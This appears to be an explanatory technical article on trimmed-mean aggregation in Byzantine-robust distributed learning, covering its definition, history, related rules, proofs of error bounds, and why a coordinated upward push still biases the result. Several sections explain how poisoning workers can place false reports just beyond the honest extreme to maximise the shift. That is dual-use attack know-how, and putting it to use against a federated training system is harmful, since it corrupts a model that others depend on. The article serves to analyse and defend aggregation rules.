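# Trimmed-mean aggregation in Byzantine-robust distributed learning, and how adversaries can still bias it upward

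## What is the trimmed mean, and why use it in distributed training?

A trimmed mean is the average of a list of numbers after equally many of the largest and smallest have been removed. Statisticians have long used it to keep a few extreme measurements from distorting an average. Since 2018 it has also been used as a defence in distributed machine learning, where many computers train one model together and some may send false results, by accident or on purpose. If enough values are trimmed, false results cannot move the trimmed mean outside the range of the true ones. They can still shift it within that range, so if the computers sending them all report high values, the aggregate will be somewhat too high.

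### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of the model's errors on data. When one machine cannot hold all the data, a common arrangement has a central server that keeps the current parameters and n workers, machines that each hold m data points of their own. Training then runs in rounds, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, set out roughly like this:

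1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends it back. The gradient has one entry, or coordinate, for each parameter, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows.
3. The server combines the n gradients into a single vector.
4. The server moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to that vector, and the next round begins.

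In symbols, with w for the parameters, g for the workers' gradients and η for the step size,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, F(g_1, \dots, g_n).$$

The aggregation rule F combines n reports into one. The general term for these reports is "updates", because in some systems a worker sends a change in the parameters instead of a gradient. F is usually the plain average.

In federated learning, the workers are the data owners' own devices, such as phones and personal computers, which the server's operator does not control. Yin and colleagues point out that these devices are less predictable than machines in a data centre and more open to coordinated attack. The standard way to model this danger is the Byzantine worker, which may report anything to the server. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals problem, a puzzle about reaching agreement when some of the parties may be traitors. A Byzantine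 worker could be a phone with a faulty chip or a saboteur's machine. Because proofs have to hold even against saboteurs, researchers usually assume that Byzantine workers have full information about the system, including the aggregation rule, and can coordinate their reports. Honest workers follow the protocol. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, and the server is not told which.

### What one false report does to an average

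A single Byzantine worker can make a plain average equal any vector U, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. With n workers in total, it reports n times U, minus the sum of everyone else's reports. For example, suppose eight honest workers report the values 1 through 8 in one coordinate, which sum to 36, and one Byzantine worker joins them, so that n = 9. The Byzantine worker can make the average 1,000 by reporting 8,964, or −50 by reporting −486.

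Weighting the workers unequally does not help, because the same attack works on any weighted sum that gives the Byzantine worker a nonzero weight. The server could set that weight to zero only if it knew which worker was Byzantine. The attacker also does not need to know the other reports exactly, since any sufficiently large number ruins the round.

The following sections use an example in which eight honest workers report the values 1 through 8 in one coordinate, and two Byzantine workers both report 100. The plain average of all ten values is 23.6, compared with 4.5 for the honest workers alone.

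### The rule

The trimmed mean replaces step 3 of the round. The server first fixes a number b, the count of values to discard at each end, and then does the following for every coordinate separately:

1. Collect the n reported values of that coordinate and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Discard the b smallest and the b largest.
3. Average the n − 2b values that are left, and use the result as that coordinate of the aggregate.

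If x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values of one coordinate, the formula is

$$\mathrm{TM}_b = \frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{k=b+1}^{n-b} x_{(k)}.$$

b must be smaller than n/2 so that at least one value is left to average. The trimmed mean equals the plain average when b = 0 and the median when b is as large as possible, since only the middle value then remains, or the middle two if n is even. Yin and colleagues use the same definition but trim a fraction β of the workers' values at each end, so b = βn.

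In the running example with b = 2, the server discards the two lowest values, 1 and 2, and the two highest, both reports of 100. It averages the remaining values, 3 through 8, and gets 5.5. This is much closer to the honest average of 4.5 than 23.6 was, but it is still 1.0 too high, even though the server discarded both false values.

A server that knew the false values were high could cut only from the top, and here it would recover 4.5 exactly. But it does not know. Had the two Byzantine workers reported −100, a server that removed just the two largest values would have thrown away 7 and 8, kept both lies, and arrived at about −22.4. The symmetric rule gives 3.5 in that case, again off by 1.0, this time downward. Byzantine workers who all report high values in a coordinate make an upward push, and −100 is the mirror-image downward push. (For gradients the direction flips once more when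 the server takes its step: it subtracts the aggregate, so an upward push on a gradient coordinate moves the parameter down.)

Sorting each coordinate separately has consequences that are easy to miss. Here are five workers with two coordinates each, and b = 1:

| Worker | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (out) | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 (out) |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 (out) |
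| E | 50 (out) | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 5 |

The server drops worker E's extreme 50 but keeps its 6 in the second coordinate at full weight. Workers A, B and D each lose one entry and keep the other. Because the server removes individual entries rather than whole workers, nearly every honest worker will lose some entries in any given round when the model has millions of parameters. The aggregate, here (3, 5), need not match any vector that a worker computed.

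Trimming each coordinate separately helps when reports are corrupted in transit. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) considers errors such as flipped bits, which can hit different workers' reports in different coordinates until every report contains a false value. A rule that selects whole trustworthy vectors then has none to select, but a coordinate-wise rule only needs the false values to be few enough in each coordinate. In a test with 20 workers, the trimmed mean withstood the corruption of one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates.

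The rule also takes little computation, since sorting requires on the order of n log n operations per coordinate. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses the trimmed mean as one of its building blocks for similar reasons. It describes the operation as conceptually simple and fast, with good performance in low dimensions, but acknowledges that its accuracy does not scale with the number of parameters as well as it could.

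### Where the rule comes from

Trimming dates back to at least 1755, when Roger Boscovich and Christopher Maire were trying to work out the shape of the Earth from measurements at different latitudes. Each pair of measurements gave them a slope, ten in all, and one slope was negative, which was impossible if the Earth was the kind of ellipsoid they supposed. According to the magazine Significance, they saw that dropping only that slope would bias the result, so they proposed dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the other eight. This is a trimmed mean with n = 10 and b = 1.

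The modern statistical case for the trimmed mean came from John Tukey in 1960. Tukey took a normal distribution, mixed in a small share of a second one with the same mean and three times the standard deviation, and examined how badly the usual estimates suffered. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, says this work set out the reasons for studying a trimmed mean instead of the ordinary one. Tukey was uneasy about dropping values entirely, though, and preferred Winsorizing, which pulls each extreme value in to the nearest value that trimming would have kept. This was meant to reduce the influence of the extremes without eliminating it. Trimming turned out to do exactly that, which Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls "rather counter-intuitive", because a value that the trimmed mean discards still has a limited influence on the answer.

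Computer scientists came to trimming through the problem of getting machines to agree on nearly the same number, for instance when synchronising clocks, while some of the machines send arbitrary values. In the method of *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986), each machine removes the f largest and f smallest values, where f is the maximum number of faulty machines, and averages a regularly spaced selection of the rest. (The trimmed mean averages all of the rest.) The safety of both methods depends on a lemma proved in the paper: if b, the number of values trimmed from each end, is at least f, then every surviving value lies within the range of the honest values. To see why, suppose a surviving value lay above the largest honest value. The b values discarded at the top are at least as large, so at least b + 1 values would be false. This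 is impossible, because at most f values are false and f is no larger than b. The same argument works at the bottom.

In the running example, the lemma guarantees that the result lies between 1 and 8, whatever the Byzantine workers send, but not that it is near 4.5. When all honest workers report the same vector, the range shrinks to a single point and the trimmed mean returns that vector, as *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves.

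Machine learning researchers adopted the idea in the late 2010s. Yang and Bajwa (2017) designed *ByRDiE* for networks without a server. They split the training of a model into a sequence of one-parameter problems, which let them reuse fault-tolerant methods built for single numbers. In March 2018, Yin and colleagues analysed the symmetric trimmed mean for training with a server and proved bounds on its error under stated assumptions. Xie and colleagues also published an analysis of it that May.

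### Neighbouring rules, and a confusion of names

Two other rules often appear alongside the trimmed mean. Like the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate separately, taking the middle reported value. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, works on whole vectors. It scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the report with the lowest score. Because it compares every pair of workers, its running time grows with the square of n.

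Rules with the same or nearly the same name as the trimmed mean are more troublesome. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proposed the "mean around median", which averages the n − f values nearest to the median in each coordinate. Phocas, from the same group, averages the n − b values nearest to the trimmed mean instead. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced a defence named Bulyan, which first selects n − 2f of the reports, then discards a further 2f values in each coordinate, keeping those closest to the median.

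*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) groups the symmetric rule and two of these nearest-to-median rules under the heading "Trimmed Mean". Its experiments use the one that keeps the n − 2f values nearest the median. The stated reason is that all three perform similarly against the paper's attack. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) treats the trimmed mean and the mean around median as separate rules, which is safer. The two can give different results in the running example, as the table shows. The honest workers report 1 to 8 as before, b = f = 2, and the two Byzantine workers report either 100 or 8.9.

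| Rule | Values it averages | Result with two reports of 100 | Result with two reports of 8.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | all 10 | 23.6 | 5.38 |
| Trimmed mean | 6, after cutting 2 at each end | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | the middle 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Nearest to median, n − 2f | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean around median, n − f | 8 | 4.5 | 6.35 |
| Phocas, n − b | 8 | 4.5 | 6.35 |

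Mean around median and Phocas recover the honest average exactly against the crude lie, because the two false values are the farthest from the centre and are the only ones discarded. Both rules do worst of all against the modest lie, because 8.9 is slightly nearer to the centre than the honest 2 is, so they keep the two false reports and discard the honest 1 and 2. The third nearest-value rule matches the trimmed mean here only because the honest values are evenly spaced. An experimental result for one of these rules is therefore weak evidence about another, even when a paper uses the same name for both.

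From here on, "trimmed mean" refers to the symmetric rule. In the table, this rule gives 5.5 whether the two false reports are both 8.9 or both 100, and it would give the same result if both were a billion. The server discards the false values in every case, yet the result is still 1.0 too high.

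## Why does an upward push still work when every false value is discarded?

The server removes a fixed number of values from each end, and false values count towards that number. In the running example, with b = f = 2, the server removes the two reports of 100 from the top, so the honest 7 and 8 stay in, and it removes the honest 1 and 2 from the bottom. The result, 5.5, is the average of the honest values without the two lowest.

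Had the server trimmed the eight honest values on their own, it would have lost 7 and 8 as well as 1 and 2. The average of 3 through 6 is 4.5, exactly the honest average, because the losses at the two ends balance. The Byzantine workers upset that balance. Their reports never enter the sum, but they take the places of 7 and 8 among the discards, and so 7 and 8 do enter it. (Banks could move Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that was a trimmed mean of their own submissions, in the same way.)

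### How high do the false values have to be?

The next table lets both Byzantine workers report the same number and varies that number.

| Both false reports | Plain average | Trimmed mean, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −16.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 5.33 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 23.6 | 5.5 |

The trimmed mean rises until the false reports reach 8, the highest honest value, and then stops. When the false reports are only moderately high, it moves further than the plain average. For example, two reports of 6 survive the trimming, and each then counts for one sixth of the result instead of one tenth. The plain average is worse only once the false reports pass 9.5. A lemma in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* (2026) gives the general limit for b = f. If the reports change by a total of δ, the trimmed mean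 changes by at most δ/(n − 2f), compared with the smaller limit of δ/n for the plain average.

The pattern in the table holds for any honest values, and the proof takes two steps.

1. **The trimmed mean never falls when a report rises.** The k-th smallest report is the smallest number t such that at least k reports are at or below t. Raising one report cannot increase the count at or below any t, so none of the sorted values can go down. The trimmed mean is an average of sorted values, so it cannot go down either.
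2. **Above the highest honest value, nothing further changes.** Once all f false values are there, they fill all f upper discards. The server then averages the same honest values whether the false ones are just above the honest maximum or a billion above it. (A tie with the highest honest value makes no difference, since equal values are interchangeable.)

Raising every false report to the honest maximum never lowers the trimmed mean (first step), and raising them further has no effect (second step). Any f false values at or above the highest honest value therefore produce the largest possible upward shift.

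*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack based on this fact. For each parameter, the attacker works out which way the model would have moved without interference and pushes the opposite way, so it pushes some parameters up and others down in the same round. The false values stay close to the honest extreme because more distant ones would be easier to detect. An attacker who cannot see the honest reports has to guess where that extreme lies, but guessing too high does not weaken the effect on the aggregate. To push a parameter up, this attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of the values its own workers would have reported honestly, then reports a value between three and four standard deviations above the mean. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and normally distributed values, a report in that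 range exceeds all 80 honest ones with a probability between 0.898 and 0.998.

The same two steps, applied in the opposite direction, limit a downward push. Together, the two limits keep the result between the average of the n − 2f lowest honest values and the average of the n − 2f highest, an interval that Farhadkhani and colleagues also derive. In the running example, this interval is 3.5 to 5.5, well inside the honest range of 1 to 8 that trimming guarantees in any case. Their bound for one coordinate also implies that the result differs from the honest average by at most f/(n − f) times the width of the honest range. That allows an error of 1.75 here, and the actual error is 1.0.

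### The size of the shift

Let h = n − f be the number of honest workers, ȳ the average of their values in one coordinate, and L the average of the f lowest of those values. Under a full upward push with b = f, the server averages every honest value except the f lowest. Those h − f values add up to hȳ − fL, so the shift away from the honest average is

$$\frac{h\bar{y} - fL}{h-f} - \bar{y} \;=\; \frac{f}{h-f}\,\bigl(\bar{y} - L\bigr).$$

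In the running example this is 2/6 × (4.5 − 1.5) = 1.0, as it should be. (The case where b differs from f comes later.)

The first factor is α/(1 − 2α), where α is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. It grows quickly with α, from 0.125 when 10% of the workers are Byzantine to 0.33 at 20%, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%. The second factor is the gap between the honest average and the lowest honest values.

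The effect of an *upward* push depends on how far *down* the honest values reach, because the server discards the lowest of them. Suppose the honest worker that reported 8 reports 28 instead, which raises the honest average to 7. An upward push now gives 8.83, which is 1.83 too high. A downward push gives 3.5, which is 3.5 too low, because the server discards the 28. An attacker who only wants a large error should therefore push away from the longer tail. Symmetric trimming would normally remove the 28 as an outlier, but under the upward push it stays in because the server trims the higher false values instead.

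The formula assumes a fixed set of honest workers, but an attacker who can choose which workers to corrupt can push the result higher. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, study an adversary who sees n genuine values and overwrites f of them. For b = f, they show that the corrupted trimmed mean is at most the average that remains after cutting the 2f lowest genuine values and none of the highest. Suppose the genuine values are 1 through 10, with an average of 5.5, and the adversary overwrites 1 and 2 with 100. The server cuts both reports of 100 along with 3 and 4, leaving 5 through 10, whose average is 7.5. Half of the 2.0 error comes from overwriting the two lowest values, which raises the honest average to 6.5. The other half arises because the false values are cut in place of genuine high ones. Below, "shift" means the distance from the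 average of the workers that remain honest.

### The worst honest data

The f lowest honest values lie below the honest average ȳ by D = ȳ − L on average. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the other h − f honest values must lie above ȳ by fD/(h − f) on average. These are the values that remain after trimming, so the trimmed mean is shifted upward by exactly that amount.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average of some squares is at least the square of the average. Applying it to each of the two groups separately gives a lower limit for the honest variance σ², here the sum of squared deviations divided by h:

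$$h\sigma^2 \;\ge\; fD^2 + (h-f)\left(\frac{fD}{h-f}\right)^2 \;=\; \frac{fh}{h-f}\,D^2 .$$

Hence D² is at most σ²(h − f)/f. Since the shift is fD/(h − f),

$$\text{shift}^2 \;=\; \frac{f^2}{(h-f)^2}\,D^2 \;\le\; \frac{f}{h-f}\,\sigma^2 \;=\; \frac{f}{n-2f}\,\sigma^2 .$$

In the running example σ² is 5.25, so the shift can be at most √1.75, or about 1.32. The actual shift of 1.0 is about three quarters of that.

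The squared shift equals f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance when f honest workers report one number and the rest all report the same higher number. For example, with n = 10 and f = 2, two honest workers might report 0 and the other six report 1. The honest average is 0.75 and the variance is 0.1875. After an upward push, the server discards both of the honest zeros and returns 1, a shift of 0.25. The squared shift is 0.0625, which is one third of the variance, and f/(n − 2f) is also one third.

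No other aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error that is a smaller multiple of the honest variance. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Fixing by Mixing* with the mirror image of the same data. Suppose n − f workers report 0 and f report 1. If the ones are false, the honest variance is 0, so a rule whose squared error is at most a fixed multiple of that variance must return 0. If f of the zeros are false instead, the server receives the same list and again returns 0, but the honest average is f/(n − f). The squared error is then f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance.

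This largest ratio of squared error to honest variance is the robustness coefficient κ, and by this measure the trimmed mean with b = f is as good as any rule can be. Published figures tend to be more pessimistic. The bound that Allouah and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean is

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

which is 2.67 in the running example instead of 0.33, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses the same formula. Their proof allows for false values that survive the trimming and for the honest values lost at either end, and it bounds all of these at once. The monotonicity argument makes that allowance unnecessary, because a push in which no false value needs to survive is already the worst case. The smaller coefficient also carries over to whole vectors. If it holds in every coordinate, adding up the squared errors and the variances over the coordinates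 gives the same ratio.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, reach a similar limit for random samples. Suppose most genuine values are 0, and a fraction α of them is split evenly between σ/√α and −σ/√α, so that the variance is σ². An adversary who may overwrite a fraction α of the values replaces all the high ones with zeros. No procedure can tell the result from an ordinary sample from a distribution with only a lower tail, but the mean has moved by σ√α/2. An error of order σ√α is therefore unavoidable if we know only that the variance is finite.

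### Normally distributed honest values

Two-valued data are an extreme case. For a more ordinary one, let the honest values in a coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let the number of workers be large. The lower cuts then remove a fraction p of the honest values, where

$$p = \frac{f}{h} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The cut falls z standard deviations from the mean, where z is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution (the point with a fraction p of the distribution below it). The surviving values are a normal distribution with its lower end missing, and their average is above the original mean by

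$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-p}\;\sigma ,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. With 20% Byzantine workers, for instance, p is 0.25, z is −0.674 and φ(z) is 0.318, which gives a shift of 0.42σ.

Half of all n reports lie below the coordinate-wise median. Under an upward push these are all honest, so they make up a fraction 1/(2(1 − α)) of the honest reports, and the median lands on that quantile of the honest distribution. Its shift is therefore Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. Loh (2023) derives this formula in *Robust statistics* as the median's worst-case bias. The last column gives the limit from the previous subsection, √(α/(1 − 2α)), for comparison.

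| Byzantine fraction α | Honest share cut, p | Trimmed mean, b = f | Median | Trimmed mean, worst honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.21σ | 0.14σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.42σ | 0.32σ | 0.58σ |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.69σ | 0.57σ | 0.87σ |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.09σ | 0.97σ | 1.41σ |

At α = 0.4 the server throws away two thirds of the honest values, all from the low side.

These are large-sample figures, but small groups give similar ones. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the expected shift of the trimmed mean is about 0.38σ instead of 0.42σ. Adding workers does not reduce the shift if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. It does reduce the random error of an honest average, from about 0.11σ with 80 independent honest workers to 0.011σ with 8,000, so in a large group the shift can be far larger than the random error. The same Byzantine workers can also shift every coordinate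 at once.

### Why the median moves less here, and when it moves more

Removing equally many values from both ends of a list does not change its median. Under a full upward push, the median of all n reports is therefore the median of the honest values left after trimming, and the trimmed mean is the average of those same values. In the running example, the values left are 3 through 8, which are evenly spaced, so the median and the trimmed mean are both 5.5. With normally distributed data, the values left stop abruptly at the lower cut but thin out gradually at the top, and this long upper tail pulls the trimmed mean above the median.

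The gap matters most when there are few Byzantine workers. At α = 0.4 the trimmed mean's shift is only about 13% larger than the median's, but at α = 0.01 it is more than twice as large, at 0.027σ against 0.013σ. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) sets out how the smallest achievable bias scales with α for different kinds of data:

- For data with finite variance and no other restriction, it is of order √α, and the trimmed mean achieves it.
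- For sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, it is of order α√log(1/α), and the trimmed mean achieves this too.
- For exactly normal data, it is of order α, and the trimmed mean falls short.

The median achieves an error of order α for normal data, and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes the median as completely resolving the one-dimensional normal problem.

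In 1964 Peter Huber proved that when the honest data are normal, the median has the smallest worst-case large-sample bias of any translation-equivariant rule (recounted in Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001, *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*). A rule is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every report adds the same constant to the result, which is true of the trimmed mean and of nearly any sensible average.

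The proof, which Loh outlines, uses two sets of reports that have the same correct answer but force different results. Let the honest values be centred on 0, and let B be the median's worst-case bias. The attacker adds false reports only above B, until the combined distribution is symmetric about B. The opposite attack gives a distribution of the same shape, symmetric about −B. The two distributions differ only by a shift of 2B, so any translation-equivariant rule must give results that are 2B apart. The correct answer is 0 in both cases, so at least one of the two errors is B or more, and the median's error is never more than B.

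The result extends to any symmetric honest distribution with a single peak. The single peak matters because the attacker can only add reports, so the mirrored curve must not fall below the honest one at any point.

Without that shape, the median can be much worse than the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues consider honest workers split into two equal groups, one reporting −1 and the other +1, so the honest average is 0 and the honest standard deviation is 1. Suppose there are 1,000 honest workers and a single Byzantine worker, which reports +1. Reports of +1 then outnumber reports of −1 by 501 to 500, so the median is +1, one standard deviation above the honest average. The trimmed mean with b = 1 discards one −1 and one +1, and equals 1/999. For the median, κ is therefore at least 1/3 however small the Byzantine fraction is, while for the trimmed mean with b = f, it shrinks towards zero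 along with that fraction.

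## What has been proved, and under which assumptions?

Training repeats the aggregation for hundreds of rounds, so a shift in one gradient matters only through its effect on the finished model. Yin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the finished model and the best possible model for the whole population of data, not just the data honest workers hold. "Bias" here therefore means the gap between the aggregated gradient and the true gradient over that population.

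### The theorem

Let F(w) be the population loss, which is the expected loss on a new data point, and let w* be the parameters that minimise it. The server trims a fraction β = b/n at each end and takes steps of size 1/Λ. After T rounds, with high probability,

$$\|w_T-w^*\| \;\le\; \Bigl(1-\frac{\lambda}{\Lambda+\lambda}\Bigr)^{T}\|w_0-w^*\| \;+\; \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta,$$

$$\Delta \;=\; O\!\left(\frac{v\,d}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\Bigr)\sqrt{\log(Cnm)}\right).$$

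Here λ and Λ are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of F, which is the rate at which its gradient changes as the parameters move. d is the number of parameters, v measures the spread of the gradient on a single data point, and ε is the margin by which β stays below one half. C depends on the smoothness of the loss and the size of the region of allowed parameters. O(·) omits a numerical constant and some smaller terms.

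The first part of the bound is the starting error, which shrinks by a constant factor in every round. The second part does not depend on T at all. If β is a fixed multiple of α, and everything except α, n and m is left out, it becomes the short form in which the theorem usually appears:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary error of learning from nm data points, and it would remain even if every worker were honest. The term α/√m is the error added by the Byzantine workers. Each honest worker averages its gradient over m data points, so the spread σ of the honest gradients is proportional to 1/√m. The false reports shift the trimmed mean by roughly α times σ.

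The ratio of the first term to the second is α√n, which exceeds 1 when f > √n. With 100 workers, about 10 Byzantine workers add as much error as the randomness of the data. With 10,000 workers, it takes about 100, or 1%. Past that point, adding workers hardly helps, but quadrupling the data per worker still halves both terms.

### What each assumption is for

The trimming fraction has to satisfy α ≤ β ≤ ½ − ε. The lower limit keeps every surviving value within the honest range. The upper limit ensures that a fraction of at least 2ε is left to average, and the factor 1/ε in the bound is the price of averaging few values. (The next section covers what happens when β is below α.)

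One assumption is that all nm data points are drawn independently from the same distribution. At any given w, the honest gradients are then independent noisy measurements of the same true gradient, and the noise shrinks as m grows. If the workers' data come from different distributions, part of the spread among the honest gradients remains however large m is.

Yin and colleagues assume that F and the loss on each data point are smooth, meaning that their gradients cannot change abruptly between nearby parameter vectors. Strong convexity requires F to curve upward by at least λ in every direction, which gives F a single minimum and makes its gradient grow with the distance from that minimum. The loss on each data point does not need to be strongly convex.

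The last assumption concerns tails. Each coordinate X of a single data point's gradient, with mean μ, must be sub-exponential with parameter v:

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{s(X-\mu)} \le e^{v^2s^2/2}\quad\text{whenever } |s|<1/v.$$

Roughly, extreme values must become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. Linear regression with features of ±1 and normal noise meets this condition, with v² equal to the noise variance plus the squared distance from w to w*, so the gradients are noisier when the model is far from the optimum.

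The corresponding theorem for the coordinate-wise median makes weaker assumptions. The gradients must have finite variance and limited skewness, and the server does not need to know α, but the rate has an additional term of order 1/m. This term arises because the median of skewed values differs from their mean even when every worker is honest, and the difference shrinks only as each worker averages over more data. The extra term does not change the order of the rate when m is at least of the order of n. For thousands of phones with a few dozen data points each, the trimmed mean has the better guarantee.

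Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, and the guarantees without that assumption are weaker. If F is convex but may be flat in places, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at most about 16Δ times the starting distance. If F is smooth but not convex, the true gradient has a length of at most √2 Δ in at least one round. This means the model passes through a nearly flat spot during training, but that spot could be a good solution or a poor one.

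### The proof in two steps

The first step bounds the error of one aggregated gradient, one coordinate at a time. Let μ be the true value. Suppose that the honest average is within t of μ and that every single honest value is within s of it. The values that the server keeps are the honest ones, minus the honest ones it discarded, plus any false ones that survived. Measured from μ,

- the honest values add up to at most nt,
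- the discarded honest values, of which there are at most 2b, add up to at most 2bs,
- the surviving false values, of which there are at most f, add up to at most fs, because trimming has confined them to the honest range.

The server divides by n − 2b, and f is at most b, so

$$|\mathrm{TM}_b-\mu| \;\le\; \frac{nt+2bs+fs}{n-2b} \;\le\; \frac{t+3\beta s}{1-2\beta}.$$

At a fixed w, t is of order v/√(nm) and s is of order v√(log n)/√m, which already gives the two terms of the rate.

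This bound is loose. If the true value in the running example is 4.5, then t = 0, s = 3.5 and β = 0.2, and the bound is 3.5. That is no better than knowing that the result lies between 1 and 8, and the actual shift was 1.0. The bound is loose partly because the proof treats every discarded honest value as if it were as far out as the most extreme one. With 8,000 normally distributed honest values, the most extreme is nearly 4σ from the mean. When 20% of workers are Byzantine, the honest values trimmed because of an upward attack are on average only 1.27σ below the mean. The extreme also moves outward as n grows, while the average of the trimmed group does not, so some of the logarithm in the theorem comes from the method of proof.

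Yin and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every w at once. A bound at one fixed w would not be enough, because workers reuse the same data in every round. The model comes to depend on that data, and the Byzantine workers, who may know all of it, could steer the model towards parameters where the honest gradients happen to be inaccurate. To prove the stronger bound, they lay a fine grid over the allowed parameters, show that the bound probably holds at every grid point, and use smoothness to extend it to the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and covering them all raises the error in each coordinate by a factor of about √d.

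The second step follows this error through training. If the aggregated gradient is never more than Δ from the true one, each round gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\| \;\le\; \Bigl(1-\frac{\lambda}{\Lambda+\lambda}\Bigr)\|w_t-w^*\|+\frac{\Delta}{\Lambda}.$$

Each round shrinks the old error and adds a new one of at most Δ/Λ. The added errors form a geometric series with a sum of at most (Δ/Λ)·(Λ + λ)/λ. Since λ is no larger than Λ, this sum is at most 2Δ/λ, which is the term in the theorem's error bound that does not shrink with more rounds.

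### Why more rounds do not remove the bias

An upper bound alone does not prove that the error persists. A model with one parameter shows that it does. Let the loss be

$$F(w)=\frac{\lambda}{2}(w-w^*)^2,$$

so the true gradient is λ(w − w*). If an upward push adds a constant bias B to it, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\bigl(\lambda(w_t-w^*)+B\bigr).$$

The parameter stops moving when the bracket is zero, at w = w* − B/λ. At w*, the true gradient is zero but the aggregated one is B, so the server keeps stepping until the slope of the loss cancels the bias. The step size η affects how quickly the model reaches this point, but not where it is.

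For example, suppose the workers are estimating the mean of a quantity with true mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The loss on a data point z is (w − z)²/2, so λ = 1, and a worker's gradient is w minus the average of its own data. There are many workers, and 20% of them are Byzantine and report high gradients. If the data are normal, the bias is 0.42σ, as calculated earlier, with σ = 10/√m. Training starts at w = 8 with η = 0.5.

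| Round | w with m = 100 | w with m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −0.41 | −0.034 |
| 20 | −0.42 | −0.042 |

With 100 data points per worker, the model passes the correct answer between rounds 4 and 5 and then moves away from it. Stopping early would help only if someone knew when to stop. With 100 times as much data per worker, the final error is ten times smaller. In this example, the gradients differ only because the workers' averages differ, so the server discards the same honest workers in every round. Training therefore slowly computes a trimmed mean of those averages, including the effect of the attack.

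Because of the division by λ, the bias has the largest effect in flat directions. The same gradient bias moves a parameter with curvature 0.01 a hundred times as far as one with curvature 1. The excess loss at the resting point, B²/(2λ), is also a hundred times as large in the flat direction.

Other training methods cannot avoid this in the worst case. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study training in which the server adds noise to hide each participant's data, but one of their lower bounds does not depend on the noise. Under this bound, for some strongly convex losses, every distributed algorithm ends up at an expected squared distance of at least order (f/n)·G²/λ² from the honest workers' optimum, where G² is a limit on the variance of the honest gradients. The square root of this bound has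 the same form as B/λ, with a bias B of order √(f/n)·G.

### How close the theorem is to the best possible

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for estimating the mean of normal data, which is a special case of their learning problem. Every algorithm has a constant probability of an error of at least order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}},$$

however much the workers communicate. In this proof each worker is Byzantine with probability α, independently of the others, so α is the expected fraction. The paper states a belief that the result extends to a fixed fraction.

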